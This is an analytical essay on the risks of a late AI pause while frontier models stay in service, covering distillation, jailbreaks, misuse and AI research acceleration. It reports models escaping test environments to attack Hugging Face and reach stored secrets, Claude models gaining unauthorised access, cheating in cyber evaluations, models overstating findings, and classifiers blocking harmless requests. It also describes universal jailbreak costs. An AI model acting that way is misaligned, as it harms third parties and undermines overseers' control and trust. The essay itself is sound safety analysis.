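Distillation lets a company reproduce part of what a model does without access to its weights, by training its own model on the original's answers to a very large number of requests. Developers often do this with their own models to make smaller and cheaper versions. It becomes copying when a competitor does it in violation of the owner's terms of use.

In April 2026, the US government made its first broad public accusation that groups based mostly in China were using proxy accounts to extract abilities from American models. The accusation came in a memo by Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, described in Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026). Kratsios promised that the government would share information about attacks and help companies coordinate. An article in Lawfare welcomed the quick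 response but found these measures underwhelming.

In September 2026, three US agencies named six companies in a joint warning to American developers, *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns*. The NSA (the main US signals intelligence agency), CISA (which is responsible for civilian cybersecurity) and the FBI accuse the companies of extracting billions of tokens through millions of requests since at least late 2024, probably with the Chinese government's knowledge.

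| Company | Period | Some of the models it allegedly copied | Model it improved or trained |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | Late 2024 to mid-2025 | GPT-4o, Claude 3.7, Gemini 2.5 Pro | R1 and V3 |
| Moonshot AI | Since at least mid-2025 | GPT-4o, Claude Fable 5 | Kimi-K2 and Kimi-K3 |
| Alibaba | Late 2025 | Claude Opus, Claude Sonnet, GPT-5 | Qwen family |
| MiniMax | Late 2025 | Claude Sonnet 4, Gemini 2.5 Pro | M2 |
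| StepFun | Late 2025 to early 2026 | Claude Opus 4.5, GPT-5.2 | Step 4 |

The sixth company, Z.AI, had allegedly extracted billions of tokens from GPT-5.5 by mid-2026. The agencies advise American developers to look for suspicious patterns of use, share their findings with one another, and subtly alter the answers their models give to suspected copiers.

Some of the details are inconsistent. The agencies say that DeepSeek copied GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, among other models, between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train R1 and V3. But R1 came out in January 2025, and neither American model was available until the second half of that year. DeepSeek released later updates of V3, which may explain part of the list. The models that Moonshot allegedly copied also include one that OpenAI had published for anyone to download, so copying it would not have involved stealing secrets.

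These problems weaken the advisory as a record of who copied what, but they do less to weaken the general claim that large-scale copying takes place. Google, for example, has separately described a campaign of 100,000 requests to Gemini. But much of the agencies' evidence presumably comes from American competitors of the six Chinese companies, so outsiders should be careful with the stronger claim that distillation is the core of their strategy rather than a supplement to their own research.

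The Moonshot case is the most relevant to a pause. Claude Fable 5 came out in June 2026, and by September the agencies were reporting that Moonshot had used a significant amount of the model's output to train Kimi-K3. If they are right, a company outside the United States was training a model on the output of one of the world's most capable models within about three months of its release.

It is less clear how much ability this transfers. A copier sees only the answers to its own questions, and some developers hide or summarise their model's reasoning. The copier also needs a good model of its own to train. If the original refuses to discuss weapons, the copy will learn little about them directly from its answers. But skill at coding or at carrying out long tasks may transfer well, and the copy may lack the original's safeguards.

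Anthropic has tried to measure the effect of distillation attacks by training models on transcripts of its own model's work. According to ai.rud.is, the company counts an attack as successful if the attacker collects roughly 10,000 or more transcripts and they produce a real improvement on tests of high-risk abilities. Summarising the model's reasoning and paraphrasing the text between its actions clearly reduced the improvement in coding and hacking. The results in biology were mixed, and Anthropic described the defences as "not yet highly robust" against deliberate attempts to get round them.

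If each of those 10,000 transcripts contains 10,000 tokens, the total is 100 million tokens, or about 400 megabytes of text. A 1-terabyte model is 2,500 times as large. Under an outgoing limit of 1 gigabyte a day, a thief would need nearly three years to copy the weights, but a distiller could collect the transcripts in about ten hours.

Distillation also takes little computation. By the rule of thumb that training a model with N parameters on D tokens takes 6ND operations, training an existing model on 100 million tokens takes one hundred-thousandth of the computation needed to train a model of the same size on 10 trillion. Using 10 billion tokens would still take only a thousandth. A moratorium that covered only large training runs would probably leave distillation legal, and inspectors looking for giant clusters would be unlikely to notice it.

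During a late pause, companies behind the frontier could keep learning from the leading models while those models stayed in service, and they could keep narrowing the gap because the leaders would no longer be training better ones. The gap may never close completely, because imitation copies only part of an ability, and copying alone is unlikely to take a company much past the original. But if the original is past the danger threshold, a somewhat worse copy may be too.

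Distillation, unlike theft, requires continued access to the model. A developer that withdraws a model immediately stops further copying, though it cannot recover transcripts that other companies have already saved. ai.rud.is reports Anthropic's concern that stricter checks on customers and better defences against distillation make stealing the weights more attractive. A pause that closed off distillation without better protecting the weights could therefore push some copiers towards theft.

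### Attacks by models under test

A model can also do harm without an outsider obtaining or copying it. On 16 July 2026 Hugging Face disclosed that an autonomous AI system had attacked its infrastructure (Hiscott and Hendrycks, *Internal Models Escape OpenAI and Anthropic*, 2026). Five days later OpenAI said that its models were responsible. According to ABC News' *OpenAI says its AI models escaped testing environment* (2026), OpenAI had been testing the abilities of GPT-5.6 Sol and a more advanced, unreleased model. Without instructions from any person, the models got onto the open internet and attacked Hugging Face to find material that would help them complete the test.

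During the intrusion, the agents ran code on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers, according to International Business Times' *OpenAI's Models Were Already Breaking Rules* (2026). They also got into OpenAI's own systems and reached hundreds of stored secrets (in computing, usually passwords and access keys). Hugging Face said it detected and analysed the attack largely with its own AI. There is no public evidence that the models copied their own weights or anyone else's private weights.

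Other developers' models have behaved similarly. *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (Anthropic, 2026) discusses three incidents in which Claude models under evaluation gained unauthorised access to real computer systems. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, ran one hacking challenge 122 times in late July with several models that it had deliberately connected to the internet. According to ai.rud.is, a model took action against real targets in ten of those runs. Claude Mythos 5 took 17 of the 19 actions, and GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two.

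Testers ran most of these models without their usual safeguards against hacking, to find out what the models could do. The rate in the institute's test, about 8% of runs, is therefore a poor guide to ordinary use but a better one to what might happen during a pause, when researchers would presumably keep testing dangerous models, often without those safeguards.

Keeping a dangerous model from the public does not make it harmless, and outsiders may not know it exists. The Next Web reports that Anthropic has an internal model, somewhat more capable than Mythos 5, that it does not plan to release. Inspectors who checked only the models on sale would miss it.

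The danger is also hard to separate from the main benefit of pausing late. In Bostrom's model, safety research speeds up during a late pause because researchers can work with the real system, which requires running it. They could do much of this work on computers isolated from outside networks. But a developer that wanted to know how a model behaves on the real internet would have to accept a less realistic test or risk another incident like the one at Hugging Face.

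## Tests of misuse while models stay in service

If a moratorium stops only training, someone who wants to misuse an existing model needs only an account and a way past the safeguards, which is usually much easier than stealing the weights. Researchers have tried to measure this danger by giving models to novices in a laboratory, having models attack simulated computer networks, and having experts try to get past the safeguards. Developers also publish some of the misuse they detect among their customers.

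### Novices in the laboratory

The best-controlled evidence on biology comes from a randomised trial in the summer of 2025, reported in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026). The 153 participants, mostly undergraduates, had at most two weeks of relevant laboratory experience. They worked in a real laboratory for 39 four-hour sessions. Half, chosen at random, could use the internet and the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the safety classifiers switched off. The other half had only the internet.

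Nobody taught the participants any techniques or told them which materials to use. The three core tasks were to grow human cells, assemble pieces of DNA and produce a harmless virus, which together resemble the work of building a virus from its genetic sequence. The staff who assessed the results did not know which participants had used AI.

| Outcome | With AI | Internet only |
|---|---|---|
| Completed all three core tasks | 5.2% (4 of 77) | 6.6% (5 of 76) |
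| Completed the cell task | 68.8% | 55.3% |
| Completed the cell task (regular attenders only) | 79.7% | 62.5% |

Only the difference in the last row is statistically significant. However, so few people completed the core tasks that the trial could easily have missed a real effect. The researchers had planned for completion rates of 18.8% in the internet group and 40.4% in the AI group. At the actual rates, the trial had a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success and a 73% chance of detecting a tripling.

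When Hong and colleagues pooled all the tasks after the fact, they estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a 95% range from 0.74 to 2.62. The AI group was also ahead at 21 of the 22 steps the researchers tracked. The trial is good evidence against a very large effect for these models and these users, but it is compatible with a moderate one.

The trial could underestimate the danger during a pause. The models tested are now more than a year old. Participants also had only 156 hours in the laboratory and could not study the subject elsewhere. During a two-year pause, a determined person could spend about 4,000 hours on a project, using the same model throughout. On the other hand, the trial supplied a working laboratory and simplified some steps, whereas a real attacker would have to find a place to work and obtain the materials. Both groups rated YouTube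 more helpful than any single AI model. That suggests novices struggled with skills that are easier to learn by watching, and better text answers from models may not fix this quickly.

AI helps much more with planning than it did with this laboratory work. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) asked people without a scientific background to write step-by-step laboratory instructions for recovering a virus. Those with a frontier model had 4.7 times the odds of writing feasible instructions, compared with people who had only the internet (95% range 2.8 to 7.9), according to AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* from December 2025. For example, if 20% of the internet group had succeeded, about 54% of the AI group would have.

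AISI adds that novices in its internal studies could succeed at hard laboratory tasks with a model's help, and that those who used the model more did better. It gives no figures, and the heavier users may have done better because they were more motivated. In the trial by Hong and colleagues, heavier users were not significantly more likely to complete the cell task.

The exercise with Claude Mythos 5.2 that Mowshowitz describes is far more recent, but its graders estimated the time saved rather than measuring it against people who worked without the model. The most careful measurement therefore covers the oldest models, and there is a real chance that a repeat of the 2025 trial with current models would find a larger effect.

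### Attacks on simulated networks

Tests of hacking ability are easier to repeat, so they keep up better with new models. AISI sets models short tasks in which they must find and exploit a weakness in a computer system. Before April 2025 no model could complete any of the expert-level tasks. Claude Mythos Preview, the restricted model that Anthropic announced in April 2026, succeeded at 73% of them, according to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*.

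AISI also builds simulated company networks. An attack on one of them, called The Last Ones, takes 32 steps, from first exploring the network to controlling all of it. AISI estimates that this would take a person 20 hours. Mythos Preview was the first model to finish the attack, succeeding in 3 of its 10 attempts, and it completed 22 steps on average. The next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16.

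In May, AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reported results for a newer version of the same model. This version finished The Last Ones in 6 of 10 attempts and Cooling Tower, a second network that no model had completed before, in 3 of 10. With so few attempts, the rise from 3 to 6 on The Last Ones could be luck, but the Cooling Tower results make a real improvement more likely.

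These tests show that a model can carry out a long attack by itself, but not that it would succeed against a well-defended company. AISI's networks had no defenders working to stop the attack, and the model started with network access and was not penalized for setting off alarms. AISI concludes that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended networks, but says it cannot tell whether the model could attack well-defended ones. In July 2026, AISI also reported cheating in all of its cyber capability evaluations, so some successes may reflect shortcuts rather than hacking skill.

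Weakly defended networks are still a serious problem because many criminals do not care whom they attack. If each attack has a 30% chance of success, a criminal who attacks five weakly defended companies has an 83% chance of taking over at least one of their networks.

AISI also tracks the length of the tasks that models can complete reliably, measured by how long a human expert would need. In February 2026 it estimated that this length had doubled every 4.7 months since late 2024. Three months earlier, it had estimated a doubling time of 8 months. Claude Sonnet 4.5, from September 2025, could do 16-minute tasks with 80% reliability. Mythos Preview succeeded on every attempt at the six tasks that take experts more than eight hours, so the test can no longer measure how good the best models are. The newest models, including those that OpenAI rates Critical for cybersecurity, are presumably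 even better.

This trend is a reason to prefer a late pause to none. At one doubling every 4.7 months, task length would grow about 34-fold in two years. A pause that held would prevent most of that growth, although attackers would still gain some of it from better tools and more computing power at inference.

### How long safeguards hold

A jailbreak is a technique for getting a model to answer requests that its safeguards should block. A universal jailbreak works for a wide range of such requests, so once one person finds it, many others can use it.

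Safeguards have improved a great deal, at least on the best-protected models. AISI's experts needed 10 minutes to find a universal jailbreak for biological requests on one model, and over 7 hours on another released six months later. But by December 2025 AISI had found universal jailbreaks in every system it had tested, and the jailbroken models gave answers almost as accurate as those of a similar model with no safeguards. In February 2026, AISI announced an automated technique that could produce universal jailbreaks even against the best-defended systems.

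Claude Fable 5 seems to have held up better. Before its release in June 2026, Anthropic, the US government, AISI and several outside firms spent a total of thousands of hours attacking its safeguards. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) says that none found a universal jailbreak against its cybersecurity safeguards, though Anthropic expects that someone eventually will. This total is not directly comparable with AISI's 7 hours, because it combines the work of many teams and AISI's figure is for biology. Still, the difference is probably too large to be explained only by how the testers counted hours.

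Other developers are well behind. The research group FAR.AI ran the same attacks against four models and estimated what a low-effort attacker would have to spend to find a universal jailbreak (*Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard*, 2026).

| Model | Estimated cost of a universal jailbreak |
|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | None found; probably more than $14,000 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None found; probably more than $14,000 |
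| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Less than $300 |
| Grok 4.5 | $58 for all the subjects tested; $24 for hacking alone |

Even $14,000 is not much money for a criminal group, let alone a state. FAR.AI also notes that skilled attackers found up to ten times as many universal jailbreaks in some models. A cheap jailbreak for a model well below the danger threshold is a much smaller problem than an expensive one for a model above it, and the leaderboard does not measure whether the models are capable enough to help with something catastrophic.

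During a late pause, an attacker could try every model still in service and use whichever dangerous one had the weakest safeguards. A pause agreement could address this by requiring known defences on any dangerous model kept in service. FAR.AI says that every weakness it found has a known defence that other developers already use. Developers could add many of these defences without any frontier training.

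A jailbreak that takes seven hours of expert work to find only has to be found once. If a thousand people then use it, the work comes to about 25 seconds per person. How quickly a developer notices and blocks a jailbreak may therefore matter more than how long it took to find.

### What developers catch

Tests measure what people could do with a model, and developers' records show some of what people actually try. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026) covers operations that the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026, including hacking, fraud, surveillance, influence campaigns, weapons development, biological misuse and distillation.

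In one case, a group that Anthropic links to Russian espionage targeted more than 20 organisations, many of them Ukrainian and European government bodies. Its AI agents tested its malware against security products and rebuilt any malware that the products detected. In another, criminals whom Anthropic suspects of working with the data-theft group ShinyHunters copied more than 2,100 sets of login credentials belonging to over 40 organisations in about 34 hours, with AI agents doing nearly all of the work.

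Methods also spread quickly. In November 2025, Anthropic reported that one suspected state-sponsored group had used AI to run attacks with little human help. By September 2026, Anthropic had found the same method among every type of attacker it investigated, including lone individuals.

None of this misuse involved Fable or Mythos, apart from one case of distillation. The attackers used Claude Haiku, Sonnet and Opus, which are less capable. This may be because Fable's stronger safeguards work, but Fable was also on general sale for only about two of the nine months, and Anthropic may have missed some misuse. Withdrawing only the most capable models would not have stopped the hackers in these cases. That matters less for a pause meant to prevent catastrophes, since none of these operations came close to being one.

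Records like these prove that misuse happens, but not how common it is, because Anthropic chose its most notable cases and people who avoided detection do not appear. Anthropic also has to judge for itself how much harm the attackers would have done without AI.

A larger sample has similar limits, because it includes only accounts that Anthropic caught. Anthropic studied 832 accounts that it had banned for malicious hacking between March 2025 and March 2026. The law firm Mishcon de Reya notes in *Anthropic's first year of AI Threat Intelligence rewrites the attacker risk model* (2026) that about two-thirds of them had used AI to write malware.

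### Defending with the same models

The best argument for leaving models in service is that defenders need them to find and fix software flaws. Anthropic chose cyber defenders and companies that provide critical software as the first users of Mythos Preview. AISI says defenders have reported significant advances in using recent models to find flaws, and it has used frontier models to look for configuration mistakes in its own research platform.

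A pause should help defenders more than continued development does, because it stops new models from exposing new flaws. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a new model every six months makes another 100 serious flaws findable, and that defenders fix half of the remaining flaws in each six-month period. About 200 flaws will be findable after every release if development continues, but that number will halve every six months if a pause begins just after a release.

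| Months since the last release | Findable flaws if development continues | Findable flaws during a pause | During a pause, if nobody ever fixes 20 of them |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 200 | 200 | 200 |
| 6 | 200 | 100 | 110 |
| 12 | 200 | 50 | 65 |
| 24 | 200 | 13 | 31 |

The last column allows for equipment whose owners never update it, which may include some of the most important targets, such as industrial machinery. The example leaves out new software, which would bring new flaws, although defenders could use the model to check it before release.

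Fixing software flaws can increase risk in the short run, because a published fix reveals the flaw to attackers. Anthropic describes criminals who race to exploit such flaws before everyone has installed the fix. If AI finds far more flaws than companies can deal with, the first months of a pause might be more dangerous than the months before it.

It is hard to say whether defences would improve faster than misuse spreads, because the available measurements are of quite different things.

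| What changed | Measured speed |
|---|---|
| Expert time needed to bypass biological safeguards | From 10 minutes to over 7 hours, between models released six months apart |
| Length of hacking task that the best models can complete | Doubled every 4.7 months, and more recently faster |
| Lag of open-weight models behind closed ones in hacking | 4 to 7 months, down from 6 to 10 |
| Spread of AI-run attacks from one suspected state group to all types of attacker | Within about 10 months |
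| Repair of one reported bypass of Fable 5's safeguards | Less than three weeks |

On the best models, safeguards have recently improved faster than hacking ability. But safeguards only delay misuse, because they lose much of their value once a model without them can do the same things. AISI uses the term "adaptation buffer" for the time between when defenders learn of a dangerous ability and when attackers can use it. This buffer may last only a few months if open-weight models keep improving, but it could last for years if the pause covers them too, and defenders would then have a good chance of using it well.

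This case is much weaker for biology. A software company can send a fix to millions of computers in a day, but no one can do that for human immune systems. Vaccines, stockpiles of protective equipment and better checks on DNA orders would all help, and two years would be enough for some of that work. But it would also take money and political effort, which a pause would not supply. A long late pause with models in service therefore looks fairly good if the main worry is hacking, but considerably worse if it is biological weapons.

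### Full service, vetted customers or withdrawal

Governments that agree to a late pause could leave dangerous models open to everyone, restrict them to vetted customers, or withdraw them. They could also set different rules for different subjects, as Anthropic does with Fable and Mythos.

Full service keeps most of the benefits but depends almost entirely on safeguards, and strict safeguards hinder legitimate users. Anthropic set Fable's classifiers to block many requests that were probably harmless. In August, *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (Anthropic, 2026) announced a change that cut the number of biology questions diverted to a weaker model by about 85%, mostly to help people with everyday medical and educational questions. Anthropic also blocks a good deal of ordinary security work on Fable, such as breaking into a client's network to test it, and expects to keep doing so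 until it can better limit access to people it knows to be acting in good faith. This makes the public version less useful to many of the defenders the model is meant to help.

Vetting customers solves part of that problem by giving defenders the full model and most criminals nothing. But vetting an organisation does not vet everyone who can log in, as the contractors who misused their access to Mythos Preview showed. Criminals can also steal access. One of the criminal groups in Anthropic's September report took the keys that a victim used to connect to an AI service, then used one of them for about three weeks to attack other organisations. An attacker in the same report claimed to have earned rewards of $2,000 and $5,000 for reporting security flaws to two companies that it was also extorting. On paper, such a person might look like a security researcher who should have access.

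The clearest example of withdrawal followed a US government order in June 2026. Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on 9 June. On 12 June, the government ordered it to stop all foreign nationals from using them, including its own foreign employees. A US official confirmed that the Commerce Department had sent the order, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026). Anthropic could not reliably check its users' nationality, so it cut off everyone.

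The government had learned that Amazon researchers could get Fable to identify software flaws despite its safeguards, and in one case to write code showing how to exploit a flaw. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) argues that this was not very dangerous. In Anthropic's tests, several weaker models found the same flaws, and every model it tried could write the same code. Anthropic had a commercial interest in this conclusion. But if the conclusion is right, the order did little to reduce that danger, because attackers could have used other models throughout.

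The withdrawal was disruptive. Anthropic described Fable as a model deployed to hundreds of millions of people, and they lost it without notice. The defenders who used Mythos also lost access. On 26 June the government let Anthropic restore Mythos to more than 100 US companies and federal agencies, but its foreign partners waited longer. Fable returned on 1 July, 19 days after the order. Anthropic's other models stayed in service, so most customers could carry on with something slightly worse. A pause that withdrew every comparable model for two years would be much more disruptive.

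The order also led to some changes. Anthropic trained a new classifier that blocks the reported technique more than 99% of the time but raises more false alarms during ordinary programming. The company promised to give the government earlier access to new models and their safeguards, and began working with Amazon, Microsoft and Google on a common scale for rating how serious a jailbreak is. Such a scale would be useful in a pause, since officials would need an agreed way to decide when a jailbreak justified withdrawing a model. Bove (2026), in *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*, judges that the return of both models otherwise put the market back where it had been before the order.

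The most encouraging thing about this case for a pause is that a government made a company withdraw its best models within hours, which it could not have done with open weights. The order would have been far less disruptive if Anthropic had been able to tell its users apart. The law firm Greenberg Traurig says in *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* that developers and their customers now need to consider whether they should have controls for checking users' nationality. Developers that set up reliable identity checks before a pause could restrict a dangerous model to defenders without first cutting everyone off.

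Anthropic complied with the order but, less encouragingly, immediately began working to get it lifted. It said that applying the same standard to everyone would essentially halt new releases of frontier models. During a long pause, every developer with a withdrawn model would have a reason to argue that its model was safe enough to return, and some of them might be right.

Nor did the withdrawal remove the weights, which a thief could have tried to steal at any time in those 19 days.

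## Measurements of how far an existing model can still improve

Karnofsky worries that a model could cross the danger threshold after its training has finished. Whether this could happen depends on how much enhancement can improve a finished model. The same gains could make a late pause more dangerous the longer it lasts.

### Getting more from the same weights

Developers and users have several ways to improve a finished model:

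- They can give it tools, such as a web browser or a program that runs the code it writes.
- They can build scaffolding, which is software that splits a long task into steps, stores notes and has several copies of the model check one another's work.
- They can write better prompts, for instance with worked examples.
- They can spend more computing power at inference, so that the model reasons for longer or makes many attempts and keeps the best.
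- They can fine-tune it, which means training it briefly on examples of a particular skill.

In *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023) measured improvements to existing models by the increase in training compute that would produce the same gain. For example, if a tool raises a model's test score from 40% to 50%, and a model trained with eight times as much compute would have scored 50% without the tool, then the tool is equivalent to an eightfold increase in training compute. Using published results, they found that most of the enhancements they reviewed were equivalent to more than a fivefold increase, and some to more than a twentyfold increase. Fine-tuning typically cost less than 1% as much as the original training.

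Those figures describe models from 2023 and earlier. Developers have since made many of these techniques part of ordinary post-training, so adding a better prompt to a 2026 model probably helps less. The gains also vary by task, and gains from different techniques don't simply multiply, because two techniques may fix the same weakness.

Larger gains came later from reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts many problems and the training software strengthens whatever led to correct answers. In *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), the Chinese company DeepSeek reported using this method to raise the score of a base model it had already trained from 15.6% to 71.0% on a difficult mathematics contest. Taking the most common of 64 answers to each question brought the score to 86.7%. DeepSeek later put the computing cost of training R1 at $294,000, about 5% of the figure it had given for the base model.

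Small teams can do some of this too. In *s1*, Muennighoff and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned an open-weight model on 1,000 worked examples, which took 26 minutes on 16 chips. They then made it reason longer by adding "Wait" whenever it would have stopped, and its score on the same contest rose from 50% to 57%.

Both results come from mathematics, where a computer can check the answers and reinforcement learning works best. A good laboratory plan is harder to reward automatically. DeepSeek's base model had also received little reinforcement learning, while a frontier model of late 2026 has had a great deal. Frontier models still seem to have some room to improve. In May 2026, a newer version of Claude Mythos Preview completed a simulated network attack that no model had completed before, though it is unclear how much further training that version had received.

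The easiest way to improve a model during a pause is to give it more computing power at inference, because a developer that stops training has spare chips. The first reasoning models cost only about 1% more to train than their base models, but in one comparison their chains of reasoning were about 30 times as long. By Ord's rule of thumb, ten times as much inference compute improves a model about as much as five times the training compute. Each further tenfold increase costs ten times as much as the last, so nobody could afford this for every customer. A developer or a state could afford it for a few important tasks, which might include AI research.

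### Rules that cover only pretraining

Pretraining is the long first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text. Caputo (2025), in *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier*, warned that governments were writing laws on the assumption that AI becomes more capable through larger pretraining runs, just as companies were turning to reasoning at inference. A pause that defined forbidden training by the size of the pretraining run would also fail to cover improvements from reasoning at inference.

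OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, has suggested a limit based on perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text it has not seen. Developers would agree not to train models with perplexity below a set limit until they could understand and monitor AI behaviour well enough. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, support the idea but think other ways of slowing down would work better. A company could cheat, for example by building a capable model that never uses the letter Z, which would have infinite perplexity on any text containing that letter. Auditors would notice that trick but might miss subtler ones.

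Larsen and colleagues also think it plausible that today's base models are already good enough for post-training alone to produce a superhuman AI researcher. Such a system could most likely build smarter AI despite the limit. If they are right, a ban on new pretraining might not even keep AI below the level at which it can do AI research by itself. This is a judgement by forecasters and is not based on an experiment, and they say it is unclear how far post-training can go without better base models.

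### Existing models as researchers

The best evidence on how much current models speed up AI research comes from Anthropic. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) produced the estimate, mentioned earlier, that development there has become about 1.9 times as fast. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that a small METR team spent 11 weeks reviewing data on released and unreleased models, training compute and staffing, and interviewed about 15 employees. The team was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain the acceleration, and tentatively attributed about 80% of it to AI.

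If the pace has doubled and AI accounts for 80% of the increase, Anthropic would be working at about 1.2 times its old pace without AI's help. But the estimate is rough. Lorica reports a range from 1.1 to 2.9, depending on how METR analysed the benchmarks, and only 1.4 when METR included other companies' models. Most of the evidence concerns tasks with clear answers. Anthropic also redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, so outsiders cannot properly check the conclusion.

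Anthropic was a little more cautious, saying in its public report in August that AI had sped up its work a good deal, "but not yet by a factor of 2" (Brinsa, 2026, *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*). In the private version, Anthropic put its central estimate just below 2 and said this was more likely too high than too low, though the true figure could plausibly exceed 2. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that the models of mid-July posed a low risk of catastrophe, and finds it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold for automated research.

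Developers' accounts rest partly on measures that can mislead. In a review of an earlier Anthropic risk report, METR (2026) found that a staff survey about AI use gave little evidence about overall risk, partly because the sample was small and people find such questions hard to answer accurately. The volume of code is also a poor guide. Anthropic's engineers were merging about eight times as much code per quarter in 2026 as in 2024, but nobody thinks research has become eight times as fast. If coding was half of an engineer's work, and each project still needs as much of the other half, even instant coding would only double the number of projects finished. The rest of the extra code would have to come from work that engineers once would not have considered worth the time. Thomas Kwa has tried to estimate the gain in research from the increase in code, but others at METR disagree with his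 result.

Results are less impressive when models work alone. In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (October 2026), the research group Epoch AI asked two models to invent a training method as good as a recent human one that they had not seen. After experiments costing thousands of dollars, GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15% of the human method's gain and Claude Fable 5 achieved 2%. Both models' write-ups overstated their findings. Two newer models did better but still did not fully solve the task, even though they already knew of the method.

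These results are compatible with METR's. A model that is bad at inventing a method can still save researchers a great deal of time by writing code, running experiments and finding bugs. Anthropic's staff also have far more computing power than Epoch AI gave its models, and they use models that the public cannot. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, notes that including recent internal models raised the estimated acceleration from about 1.7 to 1.9. ("RSI" is recursive self-improvement, in which AI builds better AI.)

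For now, existing models mostly make human researchers more productive. In July 2026, more than 1,300 employees of frontier AI companies signed a letter asking the US government to prepare to slow automated AI research. The think tank IFP interprets the letter as claiming that full automation is close. Epoch AI's test gives some reason to doubt that, but the models that had no knowledge of the method when Epoch tested them are no longer the newest.

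In a late pause, the multiplier would apply to whatever research the rules still allowed. Suppose existing models let researchers do 1.8 times as much useful work. A two-year pause would then produce 3.6 years' worth of research, or 1.8 years' worth if half of it depended on large training runs that the pause banned. Some of this research would improve existing models immediately. The rest would produce better training methods that participants could not use until the pause ended.

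A pause would still interrupt part of the loop, because without new models the multiplier would rise only as fast as people could improve existing ones. If development continued, each generation would speed up work on the next, and METR saw no obvious bottleneck that would stop this over the coming year.

### Anthropic's six-week delay

The nearest real example of a pause that leaves existing models in use began in November 2026. In his essay of 30 November, Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, mainly to improve weight security and alignment. He said no actual or suspected incident had prompted the delay. Anthropic will extend it if it is not satisfied with its progress by January.

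*Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* (Rojas, 2026) reports that the company is also transferring more than 100 technical employees from pretraining, reinforcement learning and inference to alignment, security, monitoring and safeguards, after moving dozens earlier. The company also limited full internal use of one frontier model until it had done more testing, but it kept selling all the models already on sale.

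Smaller-scale research continues, and Amodei expects it to make up for "some (but far from all)" of the delay. He calls six weeks very substantial because the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. A commenter on *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) wondered whether Anthropic had simply finished one round of pretraining and would have spent the time on post-training anyway. Another replied that an employee would probably expose this. The transfer of 100 staff is better evidence that the company is giving something up, since it would not need to move them to carry on as normal.

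Lotz (2026) reports in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* that Anthropic is experimenting with a 14-day wait before it uses each new model that "advances the frontier" for capabilities research. Amodei, Anthropic's CEO, wants the law to require a longer wait, perhaps 60 to 90 days at first, which a government agency could extend.

### Why the shorter wait may delay more

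The AI Futures Project has estimated what these measures would achieve. In *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, Gould and Bostock (2026) separately ran the group's model of AI progress to estimate how much a waiting period would delay superintelligence (ASI).

| Measure | What it delays | Estimated delay | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| One six-week delay in pretraining | Dangerous capabilities | 2 to 3 days | Lifland |
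| 14-day wait after every new model | Full automation of AI research | About 2 weeks | Lifland |
| 14-day wait after every new model | Automation of nearly all white-collar work | About 4 weeks | Lifland |
| 14-day wait after every new model | Superintelligence | 37 days | Gould and Bostock |
| 60- to 90-day wait | Full automation of AI research | About 2 months | Lifland |
| 60- to 90-day wait | Automation of nearly all white-collar work | 3.5 to 5 months | Lifland |
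| 60-day wait | Superintelligence | 126 days | Gould and Bostock |

A two-week wait can matter more than a six-week delay in pretraining because the wait applies to every new model, while the delay happens once. Suppose, with invented numbers, that each new model lets researchers work 20% faster than the one before. Work that takes 14 days with the old model would take 11.7 days with the new one, so researchers lose 2.3 days in each two-week wait, or 14 days over six generations of models. By the same arithmetic, they lose 7 days if a single model arrives six weeks late, and less if they spend those weeks finding ways to make it better.

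This also explains why the estimated delay is longer for later milestones, since more models, and therefore more waits, come before them. Gould and Bostock similarly attribute the modest effect to research continuing with the best model already in use, which is only slightly behind the new one. If each model were 50% better for research instead of 20%, a 14-day wait in the example would delay research by 4.7 days.

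The estimates are very uncertain. Lifland describes the figures for the 60- to 90-day wait as medians of wide distributions, and thinks the estimate of 2 to 3 days for the pretraining delay is slightly too low. Gould and Bostock's results come from the same model of AI progress, so they are not an independent check. The estimates for the longer waits also generously assume that the waits begin in January 2027 and cover every small improvement. In practice, a company could release a series of updates and say that none of them advanced the frontier.

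The estimate for the pretraining delay is hard to reconcile with Amodei's remark that research will fall far short of making up the six weeks. A loss of 2 to 3 days would mean that Anthropic made up more than 90% of that time. The estimate and the remark may refer to different delays, since a model can come out several weeks late without much delaying a milestone several generations away. But if large training runs matter more to progress than the AI Futures Project assumes, its estimate is too low.

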